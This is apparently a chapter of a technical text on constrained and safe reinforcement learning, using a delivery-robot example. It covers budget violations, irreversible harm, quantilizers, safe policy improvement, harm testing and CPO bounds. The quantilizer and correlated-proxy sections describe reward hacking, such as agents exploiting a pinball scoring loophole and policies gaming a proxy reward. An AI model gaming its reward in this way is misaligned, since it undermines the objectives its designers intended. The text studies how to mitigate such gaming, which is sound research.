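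Efroni and colleagues bound the second measure for the two linear-programming methods, but only the signed sum for the two multiplier methods. In a signed sum, negative excesses can cancel positive ones. In the earlier primal-dual example, λ cycled around 6 and the robot took the short route in one round out of five. If each round were a real delivery, the excess would be 0.8 once and −0.2 four times. The signed sum would be zero, but the positive part would average 0.16. Regret would also sum to zero, because the short route saves 4.8 minutes compared with the best feasible policy and the four long routes lose 1.2 minutes each.

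How much this matters depends on who bears the harm. An owner with one rug gets 200 soilings in 1,000 deliveries, on average, whether the robot alternates or randomizes with the right probability every time. But if every delivery goes to a different customer, the alternating robot exposes half of them to twice the permitted risk. Timing also matters. If a robot does all its excess harm in the first 500 episodes and compensates in the next 500, anyone who stops the experiment halfway gets the excess harm without the compensation.

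Efroni and colleagues left open whether methods based on multipliers could have the stronger guarantee. It would be enough for the policy itself to converge. If the harm of the current policy settles at or below d, the excesses tend to zero and so does their average. The entropy bonus described earlier makes the policy converge when the model is known, but if the model must be learned, the proof must also account for sampling errors.

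### Staying within the budget from the first episode

A robot that is optimistic about harm is bound to cause too much of it early in learning, because it treats untried routes as harmless. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about harm. Its first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a known policy π₀ whose harm c₀ is strictly below the budget.

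The algorithm adds a margin to every estimated cost, large enough that with high probability the pessimistic harm of any policy is at least its real harm. While the pessimistic harm of π₀ is at or above (d + c₀)/2, the robot follows π₀. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic harm is at most d. With high probability, every policy it follows across all K episodes is therefore within the real budget.

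A robot that assumes the worst about an unknown route can still explore it by taking it occasionally and otherwise keeping to a route it knows is safe. Suppose the long route is known to be clean and the short route soils the rug on half of its trips, but the robot knows only that a trip soils it at most once. It can start by taking the short route with probability 0.2 and stay within d = 0.2 even in the worst case. If its upper estimate of the soiling rate after n short trips is 0.5 + 1/√n, the permitted probability rises as follows.

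| Short trips so far | Upper estimate of soilings per short trip | Permitted probability of the short route | Minutes lost against the best feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The limit is 0.4. No episode has an expected harm above 0.2, and the robot pays for this with time.

The regret of OptPess-LP is about H³√(S³AK)/(d − c₀), which is H/(d − c₀) times that of OptCMDP. It is larger because pessimism about costs excludes good policies, and the bonus on rewards must be large enough to compensate. With H = 20 and d − c₀ = 0.2, the bonus is 401 times the margin added to the costs.

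The regret bound also has a term that doesn't depend on K. For a small building with 20 states, two actions and these values of H and d − c₀, this term exceeds a trillion minutes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No delivery can lose more than 20 minutes, so the bound gives no information about the first 64 billion deliveries. The guarantee about harm is the useful part of the theorem for this algorithm because it holds from the first delivery.

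*DOPE* (2021) takes the same approach but also chooses the transition model optimistically. Its planning problem may have no solution in the first episodes because the margins are large, so the robot starts by following the safe baseline for a number of episodes computed in advance.

If nobody knows a safe policy, but the harm c₀ of some safe policy is known, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, keeps the total violation below a constant, however large K becomes. It estimates harm optimistically and tightens the budget in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Over K episodes these amounts add up to about √K, growing as fast as the learning errors, so the robot's later caution offsets its early excesses. The constant limits the signed total after any number of episodes, even early on, before any excesses have been offset. The sum of the excesses alone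 can keep growing as long as cautious episodes offset them.

| Method | Known in advance | Growth of regret with K | Violation | Later caution can offset earlier excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | That some policy is feasible | √K | √K | no |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | The same, with a margin | √K | √K | yes |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its harm | √K | 0 in every episode | no |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The harm of some safe policy | √K | Constant | yes |

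The dependence on S and H in these bounds was far from optimal until Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility. These rates match those for a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1−γ), so by this measure a robot that can only act is no worse off than one that can sample any state at will. Part of the improvement comes from updating the model only when the number of visits to some state and action has doubled, which reduces the ways the data and the policy can depend on each other.

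Strict feasibility has a narrower meaning here than in OptPess-LP. It applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, which is a mixture of the policies from all episodes, and the proof divides the signed violation by K. Individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Because their policies remain in the mixture, a robot that uses the returned policy will occasionally run one from early in learning, which may exceed the budget.

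For the small building, with ζ = 0.2 and a tolerated loss of 1 minute, the strict count is 3.2 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At one delivery an hour, that would take about 365,000 years. A real building with two routes is far easier than the worst problem of its size, but the theorem doesn't show how much easier.

### When the robot cannot see the whole state

All these methods assume that the robot observes its state. If it has to guess from a blurred camera image whether the rug is under its wheels, the best policy may depend on everything it has seen. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) treats the last l actions and the observations around them as the state of an ordinary CMDP, and runs a primal-dual algorithm on it.

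This works if old information fades. They assume that, whenever two different histories continue with the same action and observation, the resulting beliefs about the state move closer by a factor of at least 1 − κ. For rewards and harm between 0 and 1 per step, ignoring everything before the window then changes any value by at most

e(l) = 2(1−κ)ˡ/(1−γ)².

A planner that tightens its budget by e(l) keeps the real harm within d. With κ = 0.9, γ = 0.95 and a window of six steps, e(l) is 0.0008. For the delivery robot, which has a margin of 0.2, Zaccaria and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss in the best achievable task value is about 0.16 minutes. But if the robot can receive four different observations and take two actions, there are about a million possible windows of that length. With κ = 0.3, the same accuracy requires 39 steps and more than 10³⁵ windows. Zaccaria and colleagues also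 bound the average task loss and violation during learning, and they observed convergence in small gridworlds at several window lengths.

The assumption fits a robot that loses track of its position and finds it again, but it excludes many side effects. If a robot remembers knocking over a vase in a room it has left, nothing it sees in the corridor brings its belief closer to that of a robot that didn't knock the vase over. The two beliefs stay as far apart as possible, so κ would have to be zero.

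### Why irreversible harm needs prior knowledge

Suppose a robot has to use a goods lift with two unmarked buttons. In world 1, the left button calls the lift and the right one sets off sprinklers that destroy an archive. In world 2, the buttons are swapped. The worlds are otherwise identical, so the robot can't tell which one it is in until it presses a button.

For any learning algorithm, let u be the probability that it ever presses a button, and q the probability that its first press is on the left, given that it presses one. Both u and q are the same in the two worlds, because the algorithm has the same information in both. The probability that its first press destroys the archive is u(1 − q) in world 1 and uq in world 2. These add up to u, so at least one of them is u/2 or more.

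A robot that is certain to act therefore has at least a 50% chance of destroying the archive in one of the two worlds. Keeping that chance at or below 20% in both worlds requires u to be at most 0.4, so at least 60% of such robots never use the lift. With ten buttons of which only one is safe, the bound rises from u/2 to 0.9u. More computing power or a cleverer rule for exploring doesn't help, because the bound holds for every rule.

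This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, because they assume that every episode starts afresh. If somebody restored the archive each night, pressing the wrong button would ruin only one episode, and the robot would learn which button to use. If nobody restores it, one press can ruin all later episodes, and regret grows in proportion to K. The simulator results avoid the problem more completely, because the millions of floods used for learning are simulated and harm nobody.

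The budgets in these theorems don't protect against permanent harm either. A robot that destroys something irreplaceable with probability 0.2 in each episode has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten episodes. To keep the risk low over any number of episodes with one fixed budget, the owner has to set d = 0. Harm is never negative, so no policy can stay strictly below that budget. Then ζ = 0, and the strict sample counts and the regret bound of OptPess-LP become infinite.

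### What restores a guarantee

One remedy is to start with a known safe policy. If the robot knows that it can use the stairs, it can deliver forever without touching the buttons. This keeps harm at zero but puts no limit on regret, because under a zero budget the robot may never find out whether the lift is faster. A known safe policy helps the robot learn only if the budget allows some harm, or if the robot can also learn something about the alternatives from data collected under the safe policy.

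Another is reversibility. If the robot can get back from every state to where it started, no mistake is permanent, and the harm it does is limited by the time the robot takes to return. Efroni and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and Ratliff that stays within its constraints throughout a single unending run. The method needs this kind of environment, a safe initial policy and known transition probabilities. Efroni and colleagues consider these requirements too strong for practical use.

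Where only some actions are reversible, the robot can limit itself to those it has reason to think it can undo, but this requires prior knowledge about the transitions, such as knowing that doors open from both sides. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 independent excursions has a 99% chance of a safe return, the chance of returning safely from all of them is only 37%. The state must also record anything that might break, or actions that break it will look reversible.

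The third remedy is a mentor whom the robot can ask to take over for one step while it works. The robot settles the questions described in the previous section before it starts, but it asks the mentor for help in the states it actually reaches. Suppose that the mentor, when asked, never takes an action that could cause irreversible harm, and takes the best action with probability at least 0.2. The robot lets the mentor act the first m times it visits each state, and afterwards chooses only among the actions the mentor has taken there.

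The robot then never causes irreversible harm. It starts in a state without such harm and takes only actions that the mentor has taken in the same state, so each next state is also without such harm. It can explore freely within this set of actions, using any of the methods above. It misses the best action in a given state with probability at most 0.8ᵐ. With 100 states and m = 42, the chance of missing it in any state is below 1%, and the robot asks the mentor at most 4,200 times, however long it works afterwards. It can also end up performing better than the mentor, who may choose the best action only one time in five.

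In the world with the lift, a mentor who knows the buttons solves the problem with a few presses. The rule fails if the robot almost never sees the same state twice, because it would keep asking forever. To ask less often, the robot has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to one the mentor has already handled, and a wrong judgement can cause the harm the mentor was there to prevent.

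The assumption about the mentor can also be too strong. If a battery is smouldering and may catch fire at any moment, even waiting risks irreversible harm, so a mentor who never risks such harm must already know how to put it out. A mentor who hesitates, or tries the wrong extinguisher first, doesn't meet the assumption, and copying the mentor's actions no longer keeps the robot safe.

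## Guarantees measured against a trusted policy

The mentor rule restricts a robot to actions that a trusted person has taken. A looser rule limits how much more often the robot may do something than a trusted policy does. Suppose a baseline policy π_b does acceptable harm, and a new policy never does anything more than k times as often as π_b. Then each kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, is at most k times what it is under π_b, so the designer doesn't need to supply c.

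### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a planner of this type, the quantilizer, in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible plans by task value, keeps the best fraction q of them (weighted by how often the baseline follows each), and picks from these at random. If the baseline follows plan a with probability D(a), the quantilizer follows it with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, since keeping a fraction q means dividing the remaining probabilities by q. For any harm c(a) ≥ 0,

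Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the baseline's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01 (*New paper*, 2015, a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked).

Suppose a human courier takes the short route, which soils the rug, on 1% of deliveries and the long route on the rest. The fastest tenth of the courier's runs includes all the short ones, so a 0.1-quantilizer takes the short route 10% of the time. It soils the rug in 10% of runs and takes 15.4 minutes on average, compared with the courier's 15.94. A planner with a budget of d = 0.1 would choose the same policy, but it would need information about the rug. The quantilizer would take the short route 10% of the time even if there were no rug on it.

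The harm reaches its limit here because the harmful runs are also the fastest. If the courier also broke a vase in 1% of runs on each route, the quantilizer would break it in 1% of runs too.

No other rule gives the same protection and does better at the task. If a policy followed some plan more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does, a harm that only this plan causes would rise by a factor of more than 1/q. The protection therefore limits the probability of each plan a to D(a)/q, and the best policy under this limit gives the highest-ranked plans as much probability as they are allowed.

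Baselines can also do good that the task reward leaves out. For example, a courier who stops to close fire doors is slower on those runs, so a quantilizer tends to discard them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's bound to this case. If a run's unlisted effects never add up to more than b units of benefit, and the baseline's come to a net harm of at most h on average, the quantilizer's net harm is at most

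h/q + b(1−q)/q.

With h = 0, b = 1 and q = 0.1, this is 9, so the quantilizer's unlisted effects may not cancel out even if the baseline's do. If the benefits have no upper limit, there is a guarantee only if the quantilizer imitates the baseline exactly.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task. In one task, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents that maximised the given reward exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three to which the theorem applies. Carey's quantilizers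 learned from samples of the baseline and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

### Why the robot must choose whole runs

Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, and the baseline takes each one fast half the time. If the robot takes all ten fast, its motor overheats and scorches the floor, which happens in one baseline run out of 1,024. A robot that chooses from the best half of the baseline's actions at each junction always goes fast, so it scorches the floor every time. Each choice doubles the risk, so ten choices multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

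A robot that chooses from the best half of whole runs scorches the floor in at most 2 runs out of 1,024. It also gains less speed over the baseline, taking 6.2 junctions fast on average instead of 5.

Risks can also multiply across runs. If the courier crosses some varnish on 1% of deliveries, and the varnish fails when it is crossed on three deliveries in a row, any three consecutive deliveries have a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh for each delivery can raise this to one in a thousand. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

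When chance affects a run, the robot can't choose the run itself, only a policy for reacting to whatever happens. It can draw many complete policies from the baseline's distribution, estimate each one's task value with its model, and follow one picked at random from the best. The bound on harm then holds in the real world however wrong the model is, because model errors affect only the ranking, and Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q holds for any ranking.

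### A version for finite MDPs

Drawing whole policies becomes expensive when q is small, because only a fraction q of the draws qualify. If the harm adds up step by step, as V_c does, the designer can instead solve a linear program. The planner maximises V_r subject to the usual flow equations and

x(s, a) ≤ k · x_b(s, a) for every state and action,

where x_b is the occupancy measure of the baseline. Multiplying both sides by c(s, a) and adding up gives V_c(π) ≤ k · V_c(π_b) for every nonnegative c. As with a budget, a computer can find the solution in polynomial time, and the best policy is stationary but may have to randomise.

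Instead of fixing k, the designer can maximise

V_r(π) − η · max x(s, a)/x_b(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the states and actions that π uses. If the baseline does at most η units of unknown harm, measured in task reward, this is the lowest net value that π could have.

This version covers only harm that depends on the current state and action. If the state in the last example records only which junction the robot has reached, going fast at all ten junctions satisfies the constraint with k = 2, even though it scorches the floor every time. Adding the motor's temperature to the state fixes this, but as with the count of crossings, the designer must already know that it matters. The linear program also needs accurate transition probabilities, because it uses them to compute x and x_b.

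### Improving on the baseline with an uncertain model

Safe policy improvement deals with a different kind of ignorance. The designer knows the reward but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set 𝒫, and wants a policy whose real value is at least as high as the baseline's. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that

maximises min [V_r(π, P) − V_r(π_b, P)],

where the minimum runs over the models P in 𝒫. The baseline itself scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0 even in its worst model. If the real model is in 𝒫, that policy is at least as good as the baseline in reality.

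They also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best policy for the real world. If rewards lie between −R and R, the loss is at most

2γR(e* + e_b) / (1−γ)²,

where e* and e_b are the limits on the transition error, averaged over the states that the best policy and the baseline visit. This is an improvement on a planner that trusts its model, whose bound depends on the largest error anywhere. But with γ = 0.95, R = 1 and average errors of 0.01, it still allows a loss of 15.2. The loss is also at most the baseline's own loss, which for a robot that always takes the long route is only 6 minutes, so in this case the baseline gives the more useful limit.

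Using the same model to evaluate both policies matters when they share an uncertain step. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns either 10 or −10, depending on one such step, and a better policy that goes through the same step earns 11 or −9. The second policy is better by 1 in either case. A test that compares its worst value (−9) with the baseline's best value (10) rejects it, and would even reject the baseline when compared with itself.

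The best policy may have to randomise. One change might gain 1 unit in the first of two possible models and nothing in the second, while another does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of half a unit.

Petrik and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, and that even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard. Their approximate algorithm assumes that the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, which turns the problem into ordinary robust planning. In a simulated customer-service problem, the algorithm reliably improved on the baseline, while planning with the estimated model alone could do much worse than the baseline when data were scarce.

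Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that this assumption is very restrictive. If the baseline sometimes takes every action, the assumption amounts to trusting the whole model. Their alternative is simpler:

1. Count how often each action appears in the data for each state.
2. Where the count is below a threshold N, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
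3. Choose the remaining probabilities to do as well as possible in the estimated model.

They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's real value falls short of the baseline's by at most

[4V_max/(1−γ)] · √[(2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ)] − (improvement predicted by the model),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V_max is the largest possible size of a value. For a small building with 20 states and two actions, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 20 and δ = 0.05, bringing the first term down to 1 minute takes a threshold of about 109 million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses N = 10 in its experiments. For this building, that threshold would make the first term about 3,300 minutes, although no policy can lose more than 20.

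Evidence that the method is safe at practical thresholds therefore has to come from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets per setting and report that their method beat existing ones on average and in the worst 1% of runs. They also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but not raise it. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it was even safer in their experiments.

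A guarantee on task value alone does not protect the rug, so *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) extends baseline bootstrapping to several objectives and constrains the advantage for each. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the baseline's usual choice if the baseline is followed afterwards. Advantages add up over a run as the shortfalls in lexicographic value iteration do, so a policy whose average advantage is nonnegative in every state is no worse than the baseline overall.

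Suppose the baseline takes the short route half the time and an 18-minute clean detour otherwise, for an average of 14 minutes and 0.5 soilings. Replacing the detour with the long route reduces the average time to 13 minutes without adding soilings. Any policy that takes the short route with probability p between 1/3 and 1/2, and the long route otherwise, is at least as good as the baseline on both time and soilings. But the designer has to list soilings as an objective, so this method doesn't protect against harms that nobody has identified.

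### Optimising a proxy that usually tracks the truth

The designer may know that the baseline behaves well without being able to say what makes its behaviour good. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a proxy reward R̃ whose correlation with the true reward R is r > 0 over the states and actions that the baseline visits. By their definition, a policy that optimises the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the baseline's.

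Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, rescaled so that each adds up to 1:

χ² = Σ x_b(s, a) · [x(s, a)/x_b(s, a) − 1]².

Let G̃ and G be the new policy's gains over the baseline in average proxy reward and average true reward per step, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the baseline. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · [G̃ − √((1−r²)χ²)].

The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into r times the standardised true reward and √(1−r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline. Switching to the new policy changes the average of the remainder by

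Σ x_b(s, a) · [x(s, a)/x_b(s, a) − 1] · remainder(s, a),

which is at most √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At most √((1−r²)χ²) of the proxy gain can therefore come from the remainder, and the rest must be r times the true gain.

To illustrate the bound, suppose the robot's only decision is which route to take, and soiling the rug is as bad as losing 20 minutes. The baseline takes the 16-minute route half the time, a clean 13-minute route 49% of the time, and the short route 1% of the time. The proxy counts only minutes, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.46. The table shows gains over the baseline, in minutes.

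| New policy | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 13-minute route | 1.47 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 13-minute route 96%, short route 4% | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Always the short route | 4.47 | −27.9 | −15.3 |

The bound correctly rules out always taking the short route. But of these policies, it favours the one that soils the rug four times as often as the baseline, even though the first policy is better and soils nothing. The bound limits the overall loss of true reward, so it can allow more of a particular harm in return for more speed.

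The designer also has to estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of baseline behaviour. In this example, a sample of 50 runs has a 60% chance of containing no short trips. In that case the estimated correlation would be 1, because the proxy and the true reward agree on the other two routes. The penalty would then disappear, and the planner would choose the short route.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that limiting changes to the action probabilities in each state cannot give such a bound in general, because small changes can add up over a long run. Their example is an insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin each time, until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in action probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Limiting these changes is equivalent to limiting changes in occupancy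 measures when each response is a single decision.

The experiments compared both approaches in five environments, using a neural network to estimate the divergence between occupancy measures. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Baseline | Proxy alone | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
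| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the baseline, while adding the occupancy limit produced a better one. In traffic and glucose control, the policy trained with the limit achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%, possibly because much better policies are too far from the baseline for the limit to allow.

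As in the experiments on relative reachability, the researchers chose each penalty weight by the true reward it produced, which a designer could not see. The theorem suggests a weight of √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but the reported results don't depend on using it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies robust optimisation to the same definition.

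### Choosing the baseline

A baseline has to be safe enough to copy and varied enough to improve on, and these requirements conflict. The table shows how a 0.5-quantilizer behaves with four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline soilings | Quantilizer soilings | Quantilizer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Short route 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.02 | 15.88 |
| Short route 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
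| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

A robot can't improve on a baseline that always does the same thing, however small q is. This rules out doing nothing as a useful baseline, even though it may be harmless and some impact penalties use it as a reference point. Mixing random actions into the baseline gives the robot more to choose from, but the harm from those actions counts as baseline harm and may grow by a factor of 1/q.

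Human behaviour is often the natural choice of trusted policy because people already live with its side effects. But some of its risks may be acceptable only because they are so unlikely. If a courier has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire on each delivery, a 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to one in 10,000. Over 10,000 deliveries, the chance of at least one fire would then rise from 1% to 63%.

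The designer also has to know how often the baseline takes each action, and a learned model of a courier can be badly wrong about rare actions. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance to driving down the stairs, which the courier never does. If the robot's task model ranks the stairs as the fastest plan, a 0.01-quantilizer will take them in 10% of runs. The ratio of the robot's probability of taking the stairs to the courier's is then infinite, so the bound on harm fails.

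A more accurate model of the courier prevents this but may leave few actions to choose from. A model that includes everything the courier has seen and remembers may predict a single action with near certainty. Much of the variety in a less accurate model's predictions may come from uncertainty about the courier, and nobody has shown that every action it gives some probability would be acceptable.

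Finally, all these comparisons are between two policies in the same environment. If someone has moved the rug onto the long route since last year, the courier's clean record from then doesn't show that the courier's habits are still harmless. A robot that imitated the courier perfectly would now soil the rug on 99% of deliveries. The bound would still hold, but it would allow harm on every delivery.

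## Testing whether a policy keeps its guarantee

Suppose an owner receives a finished robot and a claim that its expected harm is at most 0.2. The owner may be unable to inspect the model behind the claim, but can run the robot and count dirty rugs. To interpret the count, the owner needs to know what the bound implies about it and how much it can vary by chance.

### From the bound to a count

A budget of 0.2 expected soilings per delivery permits about 200 soilings in 1,000 deliveries. Harm on the short route is already counted in soilings, so this figure needs no conversion. If a robot soils the rug with probability 0.2, independently on each delivery, it will soil it between 175 and 225 times in about 95% of batches of 1,000, so a count of 215 is only weak evidence about whether the robot keeps to its budget.

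Discounting makes the conversion harder when harm can come late. With γ = 0.95, harm at step 100 counts for 0.6% of its size, so a robot that ruins a carpet at step 100 of every run has a V_c of 0.006. A robot could do one unit of harm every minute from minute 90 onwards and still keep V_c below 0.2. If no harm is possible after step T, the undiscounted harm is at most V_c/γᵀ. For a run of 32 minutes, about the length of the long route, a discounted total of 0.2 guarantees only that average harm is at most 1.03 units per run.

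A tester should therefore record when each harm happens and compute both the discounted and undiscounted totals. The claim is about the discounted total, but the undiscounted total is usually closer to what the owner cares about. Stopping each run at step 100 is safe for the discounted total, since later steps add at most 0.12.

The test also has to use the policy that the guarantee covers. If the guarantee is for a mixture of 1,000 policies, the tester should draw one at random before each run, as the robot would when deployed.

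### How many runs are enough

If a robot does harm in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1−p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So 300 clean runs support a harm rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, because a robot with a higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a general rule to surgeons: after n operations without a complication, for n above 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, so tests alone can rarely support a claim about very rare disasters. Nor can any number of clean runs prove that a robot with a shield never does harm, though a single harmful run would disprove it.

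The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. A robot with a 1% harm rate will eventually make 300 clean deliveries in a row, after about 1,900 deliveries on average, so waiting for such a streak proves nothing. If one of the 300 planned runs does harm, the supported limit rises to about 1.6%. Testing many candidates causes a similar problem. If 20 policies all have a 1% harm rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them passes the 300-run test.

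Most budgets permit some harm, so the tester has to estimate a mean. If the harm in each run lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed mean of n independent runs is too low by m or more to

exp(−2nm²).

With m = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at about 600 runs. An observed mean of 0.15 over 600 runs (90 soilings) therefore supports the claim that the true mean is at most 0.2. The inequality holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, so it is conservative. If each run has at most one soiling, an exact binomial calculation supports the same claim with up to 103 soilings.

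The best policy under a budget of 0.2 would almost certainly fail this test, because it uses the whole budget. A designer who wants the robot to pass has to plan with a margin for the test as well as for errors in the model. Planning with d = 0.15 adds 0.3 minutes per delivery and gives the robot about a 94% chance of passing the exact version.

Discounted delivery times lie between 0 and 20 minutes, so the same 600 runs are enough to estimate the mean time to within one minute. Testing a slack takes more work because it compares two policies. The tester has to obtain the best policy for the task, then run both it and the robot's policy about 1,200 times each.

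Some tests reject a policy only if there is evidence that it breaks the bound, which is a much weaker standard. With 20 runs and a budget of 0.2, such a test rejects the policy only if the robot soils the rug in at least 8 runs. A robot that soils the rug on 40% of deliveries, twice the permitted rate, passes 42% of the time.

### When the numbers mislead

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that test conditions match those in use. Suppose the robot soils the rug on every delivery when the floor is wet, which happens on one day in ten. A tester who makes 30 deliveries a day for ten days has a 35% chance of seeing no wet day, and would then record 300 clean runs from a robot that soils the rug on 10% of deliveries. Since all deliveries on one day share the same floor conditions, the tester has only ten independent observations, and ten clean days support an upper limit of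 only 26% on the share of bad days. In a simulator, reusing the same random numbers can make all 300 runs identical.

A test result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Take the earlier robot that starts half of its deliveries from a rug-free second depot and takes the short route on 40% of those from the first. It passes while both depots are open. If the second depot closes, the robot's harm doubles to 0.4 per delivery, even though the policy and the floor are the same. Reporting the harm separately for each depot would have shown this in advance.

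Unobserved harm is the hardest problem to detect from the data. If a camera detects only half of all soilings, 300 runs without an alarm support an upper limit of 2% on the soiling rate instead of 1%. The tester can measure the camera's reliability by deliberately soiling the rug. Detecting all of 59 planted soilings supports a detection rate of at least 95%. That check works only for harms somebody thought to plant, so people should also inspect a random sample of runs for anything they dislike. Resetting the building before each run can also hide harm that builds up over several runs. For example, varnish that fails on the third crossing will not fail in testing if the tester lays a fresh floor each time.

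### Bounds for neural-network policies

A neural network can represent policies for problems far too large for a linear program, but its designer usually can't compute V_c exactly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound for this case. At each step, its algorithm (CPO) uses data from the current policy to estimate how changes would affect reward and harm. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated harm is within the budget. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most D.

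The estimate can be wrong because the new policy visits different states. The real change in harm is the sum of the cost advantages (the extra harm from each choice if the old policy is followed afterwards), weighted by the new policy's visits. CPO has to use the old policy's visits. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by T on average, their total visits to states differ by at most 2γT/(1−γ)², and the limit on divergence keeps T at or below √(D/2). If ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, then

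V_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2D) · γε/(1−γ)².

Achiam and colleagues use γ = 0.995 and D = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the last term about 5,600ε. If harm is at most 1 per step, no policy can cause more than 1/(1−γ) = 200 units of harm in total, so with ε = 1 the bound is 28 times the largest possible harm. With a budget of 10, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.034. Reducing the last term to one unit with ε = 1 would require a D about 32 million times smaller, and learning would hardly progress. Even with the delivery robot's shorter horizon, the term is 54ε, while the largest possible harm is 20.

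A cautious update may have a small ε, but D doesn't ensure this because it limits only the average change over the states the old policy visits. The new policy can still be completely different in a state the old policy rarely visits.

The bound also assumes that each step is solved exactly, but the practical version relies on sample estimates and simplifies the objective and constraints. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that it can take a bad step and break the budget, after which it reduces harm without regard to reward. They recommend a safety margin and create one by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. Later bounds of this type have the same weaknesses. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which also constrains the variability of costs, notes that its bound loosens with 1/(1−γ)² and leaves out estimation error.

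Such a bound can still show what to measure. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated walking robots that switch to a recovery policy whenever they leave a safe region. They bound the difference in reward between running with and without the recovery policy by about 200,000 times the share of steps the robot spends outside the region when running without it. For one four-legged robot, the measured share gave a bound of 48, and the actual difference was 9.3. For another, the bound was 6,400 and the difference was 585. No run could earn more than 10,000. They don't use the bound as a numerical guarantee, but it was larger for the robot that relied on its recovery policy. That robot fell 0.39 times per run without the policy, so testing it with the policy on would be a poor way to predict how it performs without it.

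### Measured costs in a benchmark

In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit, far below the worst case. The practical evidence for neural-network policies therefore comes from measurements. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods, and one that ignores costs, in a recent benchmark, *CRAX*, on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. The cost limit was 25 per run. They trained each method ten times per setting and averaged the costs of the final policies over 128 test runs. The table counts the settings in which that average was within the limit.

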